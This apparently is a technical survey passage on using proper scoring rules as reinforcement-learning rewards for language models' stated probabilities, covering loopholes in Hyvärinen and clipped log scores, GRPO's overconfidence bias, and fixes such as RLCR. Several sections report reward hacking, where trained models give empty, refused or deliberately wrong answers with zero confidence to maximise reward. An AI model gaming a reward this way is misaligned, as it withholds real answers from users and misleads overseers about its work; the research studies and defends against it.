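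Even so, *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports that these models can get the weights right. This is probably because they generate a sample by starting from heavy noise and gradually removing it, so the sample moves towards one cluster while the clusters still overlap. That doesn't help a scorer who has only a reported density and an outcome.

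### A ripple that earns 100

The smoothness condition may look like a technicality, but breaking it is the easiest way to raise the score. Cut the line into cells of width h. Within each cell, let the log density be

−½Ku²,

where u is the distance from the cell's centre and K is a positive number. The log density is then a row of identical shallow arches that meet at kinks.

Inside a cell, the slope is −Ku and the curvature is −K, so an outcome at distance u from the centre scores K − ½K²u². If the cells are much narrower than the true distribution, outcomes are spread almost evenly within them and the average of u² is h²/12. The expected score is therefore about

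K − K²h²/24.

With K = 100 and h = 0.01, this is 99.96, while the honest report of a standard bell curve earns 0.5. The ripple changes the log density by only Kh²/8, or 0.00125, so the reported density never changes by more than about 0.125%. The report is also almost the same whatever the truth is, so it gives no information about the outcome.

For cells of width h, the reward increases with K up to K = 12/h², where it reaches its maximum of 6/h². That maximum is 60,000 for cells of width 0.01 and 6 million for cells of width 0.001.

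The trick works because the score counts the falling slope inside the cells but not the jumps between them. The slope jumps up by Kh at each kink, and there are 1/h kinks per unit of length, so a correct integration by parts would add a penalty of K on average and cancel the entire gain. But the kinks are single points, and the probability that an outcome lands exactly on one is zero, so a scoring program that calculates the curvature at the outcome will never include the jumps.

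A flat report with a ripple has infinite mass. A forecaster can keep the mass finite by adding the ripple to the log density of a bell curve, as the next table shows. The last column gives the score each report would get if the scorer penalized the kinks.

| Report, when the truth is a standard bell curve | Expected score | With kinks charged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bell curve | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 |
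| Flat with ripple | 99.96 | −0.04 |
| Standard bell curve with ripple | 100.46 | 0.46 |

The rippled bell curve has a finite mass and would look exactly like the honest report on a graph.

### Making the report smooth

A model whose form guarantees a smooth log density, such as a neural network built only from smooth functions, cannot produce kinks. Many networks instead compute functions made of straight pieces. If such a network supplies the log density, the curvature is zero everywhere except at the kinks, so the score is never above 0 and a flat report is best. This error is the opposite of the ripple but has the same cause.

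Smoothness alone does not make a reward safe when training uses a limited number of outcomes. If a forecaster rounded off every kink in the ripple over a millionth of the cell's width, the log density would be smooth and the score would be proper again. An outcome in one of the rounded parts would score about −100 million, which cancels the gains elsewhere, but only one outcome in a million would land there. A training run with 10,000 outcomes would have a 99% chance of including none from the rounded parts, and the ripple would then appear to score 99.96.

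The scorer therefore also needs a limit on the curvature, which forces the slope to recover over a stretch wide enough that outcomes regularly land there. Like the minimum widths that statisticians impose on mixtures, this limit excludes some honest reports with very narrow peaks.

When data are rounded, the true distribution has no density. A narrow bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on a recorded whole number, has a log density with curvature −1/σ², so its Hyvärinen score at that number is 1/σ². Making the curve ten times narrower multiplies that score by 100 but raises the log score by only 2.3 nats.

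A scorer could go further and accept only the centres, widths and weights of a few bell curves. The report would then be smooth and positive everywhere. But its total mass would be the sum of the weights, so the scorer could use the log score and wouldn't need a score that ignores the normalising constant.

### Why ignoring the mass is not enough

The Hyvärinen score ignores the normalising constant, so inflating a report's mass does not change the score. That closes the loophole that language models found when they wrote probability programs for a log-score reward. But it does not prevent the other failures, all of which lower the log score, though the ripple and the dip lower it only slightly. The table gives the change in expected score when a forecaster replaces the honest report with another. All reports have a mass of 1 except the one in the first row.

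| Truth | Report | Log score | Hyvärinen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bell curve | Ten times the true density | +2.30 | 0 |
| Standard bell curve | True density with ripple | −0.00000007 | +99.96 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | True density with a dip beside zero | −0.007 | +100.5 |
| Clusters at −5 and 5, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Weights swapped | −0.83 | −0.00001 |
| Two humps that meet at zero, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights swapped | −1.76 | 0 |

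Under the log score, a report with a mass of 1 can raise its density in one place only by lowering it in another. The Hyvärinen score instead rewards a falling slope, but on the whole line a slope that falls in one place has to rise somewhere else. The ripple's slope rises at the kinks, where the score doesn't count the rises. The dip needs no rises, because its slope is already 200 where the range begins. A language model that writes its forecast as a program could produce the ripple with one line of code that finds the distance from x to the nearest cell centre.

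Mixing the log and Hyvärinen scores does not solve the problem. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* notes that any weighted average of the two is also proper on its class. The log part would make the reward sensitive to the weights of separated clusters. But the scorer would then need the normalising constant again, and the ripple would still increase the reward.

### Mostly a loss, rarely a reward

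Score matching works well as a loss when a statistician chooses the family of densities and makes sure it meets the conditions. Hyvärinen showed that, for bell curves, score matching gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood. On simulated mixtures of four independent signals, its errors were slightly larger than those of maximum likelihood with the correct constant, and they shrank towards zero as the sample grew from 500 to 16,000. Hyvärinen then fitted a 200-filter model, whose constant was unknown, to the image patches.

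Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie (2019), in *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations*, use the score as a reward, though not to train a language model. An experimenter chooses a design, such as when to take measurements, then sees the data, reports a density for the unknown parameters and receives its Hyvärinen score. They show that the best design maximises a quantity that often has a simple formula, so a computer can search for designs without working out the experimenter's conclusions from each possible dataset.

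Some of the resulting designs were poor. One kind took every measurement at the same time, which determined one combination of the parameters precisely but neglected the rest. This happens because the expected score for an honest report, which is 1/(2σ²) for a bell curve, grows very quickly as σ shrinks. Suppose one design leaves two independent parameters with standard deviations of 1 each, and another leaves them with 0.1 and 10. The log score rates the designs equally, but the Hyvärinen score gives the first 1 and the second about 50. The preferred design can also change with the units or the way the experimenter writes the parameters.

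Prangle and colleagues fixed both problems by adding an adversary that rescales and mixes the parameters to make the chosen design look as bad as possible. In a simulated drug study, their method found a sensible design at least ten times faster than competing methods.

None of these studies used the Hyvärinen score to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The failures above are therefore mathematical predictions about what such a model could exploit, and no one has observed them in training.

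## Language models rewarded for the probabilities they state, from 2024

In 2024 several groups began to use reinforcement learning to make language models' stated confidence more reliable. Their rewards came from human preference ratings or from a simulated listener. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) was the first to use the log score as the reward. Others have since used the log or Brier score to train models to forecast news events. In most of these experiments the model states its probability in text, and a program has to convert that text into a report the score can handle.

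### From a question to an update

Training repeats the same steps for thousands of questions.

1. The model receives a question, such as whether US consumer prices will rise by at least 4% over a year, often with news from before a cutoff date.
2. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability, such as 0.2.
3. A program searches the text for that number.
4. The program compares the number with the outcome. If prices rise by less than 4%, the report of 0.2 earns a Brier score of −0.04 or a log score of −0.22. If they rise by 4% or more, it earns −0.64 or −1.61.
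5. The training algorithm makes the whole text, including the reasoning, more or less probable.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with that prediction.

Researchers avoid waiting for events by using past events that the model's earlier training data did not cover. They also have to keep later articles, which could reveal the outcomes, out of the prompt. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, showed the model each question only once because it began to memorize the outcomes on a second pass.

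### What the training achieved

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. The model first answered, then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10 in a separate step. PPO adjusted only the second step. The answer stayed fixed, so the model could not raise its score by changing the event its confidence referred to.

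Accuracy stayed at 63%, while the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.346 to 0.023. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.63 would also have an error near zero, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the trained model was more confident in the right one about 86% of the time, up from 59%. The improvement in calibration carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to a test of common sense, where it stayed at about 0.29.

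Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model to forecast real events rather than answer trivia. They used the Brier score as the reward, starting with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and later adding 100,000 automatically generated ones. Their best forecasts were the median of seven from a model trained with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward, much as PPO does. These forecasts scored −0.190, better than the −0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 but well below the −0.151 of Polymarket's own prices.

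In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score instead and trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions they had generated from news articles. A separate, frozen language model read later articles to determine the outcomes. On 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, the trained model's log score rose from −0.721 to −0.574. A model seven times its size scored −0.683. Always answering 0.5 would have scored −0.693, which is better than the untrained model, so some of the gain came from correcting very poor probabilities.

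Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, also trained the model to look for evidence. Their system, AlphaBet, is a version of the open model GLM-4.5-Air that searches a news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before giving a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts the same event on several dates, using only articles published by then, and receives a Brier score for each forecast. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events. On 230 later events, the share of forecasts that gave the actual outcome the highest probability rose from 41.6% to 50.5%.

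The next table compares the models before and after training. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all outcomes, so their scores are on a different scale from the yes-or-no scores.

| Model and reward | Test | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Brier | 1,265 Polymarket questions | −0.215 → −0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B, log | 293 Metaculus questions | −0.247 → −0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
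| GLM-4.5-Air, Brier | 230 Polymarket events, several dates each | −0.731 → −0.626 | not comparable |

To find out where AlphaBet's gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to the models before and after training. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those AlphaBet had found improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, which is the part a proper score rewards directly.

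### Five proper scores compared

All proper scores have the same best report, but how a model approaches it during training depends on the score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different scores, keeping the 7,076 training questions and all other settings the same. The scores were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" scores, which weight decision thresholds as in Schervish's theorem. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5. These are the results on 965 new questions.

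| Reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.5585 | −0.1861 | 0.110 |
| Log | −0.5132 | −0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | −0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | −0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | −0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | −0.1731 | 0.095 |

The log and Brier rewards each did best on their own score, but the differences among the first four rewards are small, and the main comparison used only one run for each reward. The models also wrote texts of very different lengths, so they received different amounts of computation.

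Beta(8,8) did clearly worse, probably because only 0.4% of its weight lies on thresholds below 0.2. Fewer than three in ten of the test events happened, so many good forecasts lie in that range. Although the score is strictly proper, it gives nearly the same reward to a forecast of 5% as to one of 15%, so a training algorithm gets almost no signal from the difference.

### The program between the text and the score

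The model can write anything, so the guarantee that an honest forecast scores best on average depends on how the scoring program treats answers that are not valid reports. If the program converts every answer into a valid report, or gives invalid ones a score no higher than the lowest valid score, no answer can beat an honest forecast on average. Mistakes in the program can make an invalid answer score highest.

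The simplest case is a text that states no probability. Programmers often return 0 when something goes wrong, but log and Brier scores for yes-or-no events are never above 0. A model that states no probability would then always get the highest possible reward, while an honest report of 0.7 averages −0.61 under the log score. The experiments avoid this with a penalty. Turtel and colleagues (2025) gave such texts −1, the worst Brier score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the reward for such texts is −1 under the Brier score, −8 under the log score and 0 under the spherical score, which is always positive for the permitted reports.

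A stated probability outside the range from 0 to 1 causes little trouble if the program rejects it or moves it to the nearest permitted value (1.2 becomes the highest permitted probability). A probability of 0 is more dangerous under the log score, because the score is minus infinity if the event happens. In GRPO, the group's mean score then also becomes minus infinity, and the algorithm can no longer calculate an update.

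A list of probabilities may not sum to 1, so before scoring it, Ye and colleagues' program replaces negative entries with 0 and divides each entry by the total. An answer of 0.9 for rain and 0.9 for dry weather becomes 0.5 for each. If the program cannot recover a list, the forecast gets the minimum score, which is −2 for their Brier score.

They also use a format reward, which deducts up to 1 point for a badly formatted answer. In the simplest version of AlphaBet, the program checks whether the answer is valid JSON (a standard data format), whether all the probabilities are numbers, and whether they add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. It deducts a third of a point for each failed check. The model can lose up to half a point more for misnaming a search tool.

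Ye and colleagues prove that the format reward does not change the best attainable forecasting score, provided some model with that score also passes every check. The format reward is never positive, so it cannot raise the total above the best forecasting score, and it is zero for a model that passes every check.

The theorem would not apply if the program used the plain log score without dividing by the total, because the highest-scoring reports would then fail a check. When the chance of rain is 0.7, the report (1, 1) would score 0 and lose a third of a point for its sum, for a total of −0.33. The honest report, (0.7, 0.3), would pass every check but average only −0.61, so a model would do better to accept the penalty. A format reward encourages tidy answers, but the division by the total keeps the report in the domain.

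### Clipping a report and flooring a probability

Programs usually limit how small a probability can be, to avoid infinite penalties. Two ways of doing this look almost identical in code but have different effects.

In *Future-as-Label*, the model states one probability for a yes-or-no event, and the program clips it to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. The complement of the clipped number is the probability of "no". If a forecaster believes the chance is 0.0002, the program treats every report from 0 to 0.001, including the honest one, as 0.001, so they all have an expected score of −0.0024 nats. Higher reports do worse, because the expected score falls as the clipped report moves further from the belief. The score is still proper, because no report beats the honest one, but it is no longer strictly proper, because other reports tie with it. The forecaster therefore has no reason to distinguish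 a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

Clipping also matters when the scale is coarse, as in the trivia experiment, where the model gives a whole number from 0 to 10. With a clip at 0.001, saying 10 earns a higher expected reward than saying 9 only if the model's chance of being right is above about 98%. With a clip at 0.00001, the threshold is about 99%. The meaning of a 10 therefore depends on a constant that the programmer may have chosen only for numerical convenience.

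The other method leaves the report alone and puts a floor under the probability of the outcome that occurred. The score is

log max(q_y, 0.001).

Ye and colleagues tested this version of the log score and proved that it is not proper. Their counterexample has two outcomes with true probabilities 1 − δ and δ, where δ is below the floor. If the unlikely outcome occurs, a report of (1, 0) gets the same score as the honest report, because the floor replaces both 0 and δ with 0.001. If the likely outcome occurs, it gets log 1 instead of log(1 − δ). The false report therefore scores higher on average, by −(1 − δ) log(1 − δ).

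For δ = 0.0005, that is only 0.0005 nats. The gain can be much larger with many outcomes, such as when one outcome has a probability of 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each.

| What happens | Chance | Score of the honest report | Score for claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 |
| One of the 500 others | 0.5 | −6.908 | −6.908 |
| On average | | −3.801 | −3.454 |

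A forecaster who claims to be certain of the favourite gains 0.347 nats, even though the favourite fails to occur half the time. The floor pays this forecaster as if they had reported 1 for the favourite and 0.001 for each of the others. Those numbers add up to 1.5, so flooring has turned a valid report into an unnormalised one. (A charge of one nat per unit of mass, as in Savage's construction, would cost the forecaster 0.5 nats and remove the incentive.)

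The gain from flooring is at most the logarithm of the largest total mass the floor can create. With K outcomes and a floor of 0.001, this is log(1 + 0.001(K − 1)), or about 0.009 nats for ten outcomes. The flaw is therefore minor for a short list of election candidates but serious when there are hundreds of possible answers.

To extend clipping to lists, the program can raise any entry below 0.001 to 0.001 and shrink the larger ones in proportion until the total is 1 again. In the example, this changes the claim of certainty to 0.5 for the favourite and 0.001 for each of the others, which is the honest report, so claiming certainty no longer has an advantage. In general, an honest report earns the best expected score that any list within the limit can earn, so no other report can beat it. The Brier score needs no clipping because it never falls below −2, and Ye and colleagues used it in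 their main experiments.

### How dividing by the standard deviation rewards exaggeration

A valid report and a correctly computed score are not enough if the algorithm then transforms the score, as standard GRPO does. Subtracting the group's mean is harmless because, as Ye and colleagues show, it only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is not harmless.

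The table uses a group of two reports, 0.7 and 0.9, when the true chance of rain is 0.7. It compares the Brier score of the exaggerated report, 0.9, with the group's mean.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.9, minus the mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same, after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Before the division, the exaggerated report does worse on average because its loss on a dry day is four times its gain on a rainy day. The division makes the loss and the gain the same size. Since rainy days are more common than dry ones, the update now favours exaggeration.

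The same thing happens under any smooth proper score when the reports in a group are close together. Rainy days push the reports up and dry days push them down with equal force, as under the naive score in the rain example. The algorithm has then made the proper score improper, and training drives the report towards 1 whenever rain is more likely than not.

Ye and colleagues give a formula for larger groups. The division makes the algorithm act as if the probability of each outcome k were proportional to

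p_k / (σ_k + ε),

where p_k is the true probability, σ_k is the standard deviation of the reports' scores when k occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the reports cluster around 0.7, the scores vary less on rainy days than on dry ones, and the target for rain becomes about 0.845. Once the reports have moved there, the target moves on to 0.93. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes, so overconfidence is common but not inevitable.

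Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained reasoning models to predict yes-or-no events with random outcomes, using the log score as the reward. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

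Forecasting experiments had similar results. In the 2025 Polymarket study, 39.3% of the forecasts by a model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The division made both scores steadily worse during training but hardly changed how often the model's top-rated outcome was correct, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

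The division is meant to stabilise training, and without it Turtel and colleagues' model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Like a format reward, such penalties leave the best forecast unchanged only if a model can make that forecast and pass the checks.

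*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* also drops GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. That penalty is another transformation of the goal, because it makes the model trade forecast quality against similarity to the reference copy.

### Learning from a single outcome

Even an undistorted proper score gives a very noisy signal when each forecast has only one outcome. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and the algorithm compares the reports 0.7 and 0.75. The report of 0.75 scores 0.0275 better on a rainy day and 0.0725 worse on a dry one. The honest report of 0.7 scores 0.0025 better on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.046. The average difference would need about 1,300 similar days to reach twice its standard error.

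Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found this noise to be a serious obstacle when training a model to estimate, at any point in a National Football League game, the probability that the team with the ball will win. When they rewarded the model with the Brier score against the actual result, its calibration got worse. The updates pulled the model towards the single result that had happened and made its written reasoning incoherent.

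They made two changes. First, they scored each forecast against the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation, instead of against the game's result. If that share is 0.7, a squared-error reward is always 0.0025 higher for a forecast of 0.7 than for one of 0.75, because the game's result no longer adds noise. Second, they kept the training updates from altering the model's reasoning, either by having it answer directly or by applying the updates only to the final forecast. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading model that had received no special training.

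The new reward is limited because it teaches the model to reproduce a historical average. Singh and colleagues report that a simple table of past results got the same Brier score as their model. The market scored slightly better than both, which they attribute to live information that neither had. The method also needs many comparable past cases, which football has but most political questions lack. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that even in football, the average is only an estimate from a limited number of similar situations.

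Market prices are another possible target. They are available long before the event, but they include the errors of traders who follow one another or trade too little. A reward based on prices has less random noise than one based on outcomes, but it adds a systematic bias.

Training on single outcomes can still work, as it did for Polymarket and Metaculus, where the thousands of questions were about different events. In football, all the plays of a game share one final result, so a large training set may contain far fewer independent outcomes than examples. This could explain part of the difference in results, though the algorithm and the way each study handled the reasoning may also matter.

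### Scoring the model's own output probabilities

A language model does not have to write down its probabilities, because it already calculates them. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the softmax output layer described earlier produces probabilities that always sum to 1. If the possible answers are a fixed list, no program has to parse a written report, and the model cannot give the answers probabilities that total more than 1.

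Language models are ordinarily trained to maximise the log score of real text, one token at a time. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains why other scores are hard to use for whole texts. With 32,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and the Brier and spherical scores depend on the probabilities of all of them, whereas the log score depends only on the probability of the text that occurred.

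They solve this by applying the Brier or spherical score to each token separately. This is still strictly proper, because a model that gets every token's probability right also gets the probability of every text right. Among the translation and summarisation models they trained from scratch, those using the log score learned fastest and gave the best results, followed by those using the spherical score and then the Brier score. Switching to the spherical or Brier score for later fine-tuning improved some models.

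Shao and colleagues also give an example in which bounded scores only weakly penalise a model for neglecting rare outcomes. The target distribution gives probability 0.901 to one token and 0.001 to each of 99 others. A model that gives all its probability to the first token loses only about 0.0001 under the spherical score and 0.01 under the Brier score, but an infinite amount under the log score.

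When the model answers directly from a fixed list and the right answer is known, there is a good case for using the score as an ordinary loss, as *Narrow Decision Models* does to avoid sampling noise. The practical difference from using it as a reward may be small. *SanSi* (2026) compares the two methods on a model that chooses among listed options. Over three runs, reinforcement learning with a Brier-type reward averaged 71.7% accuracy and the direct loss averaged 72.0%. Reinforcement learning had lower calibration error in every run, averaging 0.076 against 0.093.

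Probabilities from a softmax always sum to 1, but they can still be wrong. On synthetic multiple-choice questions, the model in *Narrow Decision Models* had an average confidence of 0.865 and an accuracy of 0.678, although its training had used proper scores throughout. Dividing the inputs to the softmax by a constant, fitted on separate data, reduced the calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033. The same constant made the log score worse on public datasets, so it has to be refitted for each kind of question.

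*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that training on example answers improved the calibration of the probability a model gave to its final decision, while reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct decisions made that probability highly overconfident.

The case for a direct loss is weaker when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The loss can adjust the final probabilities for a given piece of reasoning, but its gradient can't pass back through the sampling of the discrete tokens that make up the reasoning. *Future-as-Label* applies reinforcement learning to sampled reasoning even though the outcomes of its training questions are known. The two methods can work together, with reinforcement learning training the reasoning and a softmax over "yes" and "no" giving the final probabilities.

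## When the model influences the event it is scored on, from 2023

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting the event "my answer is correct". Unlike a weather forecaster, it influences that event, because it chooses the answer. The proof that a score is proper compares different reports about one fixed event, so it doesn't cover the choice between answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the answer fixed and training only the confidence. Training both together requires a reward under which a bad answer never scores higher than a good one.

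### Answering wrongly on purpose

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence c. The Brier score pays −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

−(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

For any given answer, the theorem guarantees that the honest confidence c = p is best. An honest model then earns −p(1 − p), which depends on the answer it chose. This reward is lowest at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 0 at p = 0 and p = 1.

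If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving it with a confidence of 0.7 earns an average Brier-score reward of −0.21. Writing "banana" when the question asks for a year, with a confidence of 0, always earns 0. The log score has the same flaw. If an answer has probability p of being right, its highest expected log score is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is also 0 when p is 0 or 1. Calibration measures don't detect the problem, because a confidence of 0 in a wrong answer is perfectly calibrated.

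*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The term also applies when a model declines to answer, if the grader counts that as wrong.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Mehul Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and no calibration error.

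*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that states its confidence before it answers. When training switched from rewarding correct answers to scoring only the model's confidence, the reward rose while the responses became much shorter. In one response, the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and then wrote that it needed more context. Such a model can make a low forecast come true by refusing to answer.

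### A point for being right

The remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is to add 1 point for a correct answer. The method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), pays 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The extra point doesn't depend on the confidence, so honesty is still best for any given answer. An honest model now expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p. The model therefore does best to give the answer that is most likely to be right and to state its true chance of being right.

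Adding the same point to the log score does not work. The expected reward of an honest model is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.648. In that range the model can do better by scoring 0 with an answer it knows to be wrong. The table also includes a version that counts the Brier score twice, which has the same problem below p = 0.5.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
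|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A bigger bonus helps the log score, but no finite bonus fixes it for every p. When an honest model's probability p of being right rises slightly, some wrong answers become right, so its expected reward changes at a rate equal to the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong, both at confidence p. (The model's reported confidence c also changes, but this has no first-order effect because c = p was already the best choice.) Without a bonus, this difference is 2p − 1 for the Brier score. It is never below −1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, the difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −4.6 at p = 0.01 and −9.2 at p =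 0.0001, and it has no lower limit as p approaches 0.

### What RLCR achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To introduce real uncertainty, they removed some of the evidence, so that a third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table compares the rewards on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other datasets.

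| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness + log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. Results on single datasets can also mislead. On a common-sense test where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated only because it gives almost every answer a confidence of 85–100%.

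RLCR also improved calibration for other models, though more for some than for others. For OLMo-2-7B, calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.38 after training for correctness alone and 0.09 after RLCR. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.36 and 0.23.

An RLCR model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a confidence. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its outputs shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt.

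On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A version first trained to imitate 500 analyses written by a DeepSeek model reduced the error to 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised that accuracy to 49.8%.

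The researchers also checked whether the confidences were consistent with each other. They sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, as with the forecaster who gave each of three election candidates a 50% chance. Weighting a majority vote among the sampled answers by confidence still made it more accurate than an ordinary one.

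### Two tests of the log version

The researchers built a toy task to test whether a model would exploit the log version. The model sees between zero and five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and must predict the next draw. The model trained with the Brier version predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing, and had a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the log version almost always answered −1, which is not one of the options, with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. This follows from the formula, because under the log version an honest attempt with a one-in-three chance of success earns about −0.3, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

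*Beyond Binary Rewards* found no such hacking on HotpotQA, where the log version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version. The paper suggests that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompts may also matter, because the toy task's instructions told the model that it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the outputs that a model samples, and this prompt made the hack easy to find. The HotpotQA questions all came with the necessary evidence, so the test could not show whether the model had given up on questions that lacked it.

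### A condition for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues asked which rewards remove the incentive altogether. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward scheme non-hackable if honest confidence is best for every answer and an honest model never loses by giving an answer that is more likely to be right. They prove that a smooth scheme is non-hackable exactly when it meets three conditions.

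1. The ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every confidence c. This makes the slope of the expected reward zero at c = p.
2. Their common value is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. This ensures that c = p is a maximum.
3. As the confidence approaches 0, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

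The third check is enough to rule out hacking because of the earlier argument about small improvements. The gain from a better answer is f(p) − g(p), and the second check ensures that this gain never shrinks as confidence rises. So if the gain isn't negative at the lowest confidence, it isn't negative at any higher confidence.

If the common value in the second check is strictly negative everywhere, honest confidence is the only best report, and a better answer always gets a higher reward. For RLCR, the common value is −2 at every confidence. RLCR just passes the third check, because right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 at a confidence of 0. A reward for correctness alone also passes, but its common value is 0, so it gives the model no reason to state one confidence over another. Counting the Brier score twice fails the third check because, at a confidence of 0, a right answer gets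 −1 and a wrong one gets 0. The log version fails it because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as the confidence approaches 0.

### Models that give up on hard questions

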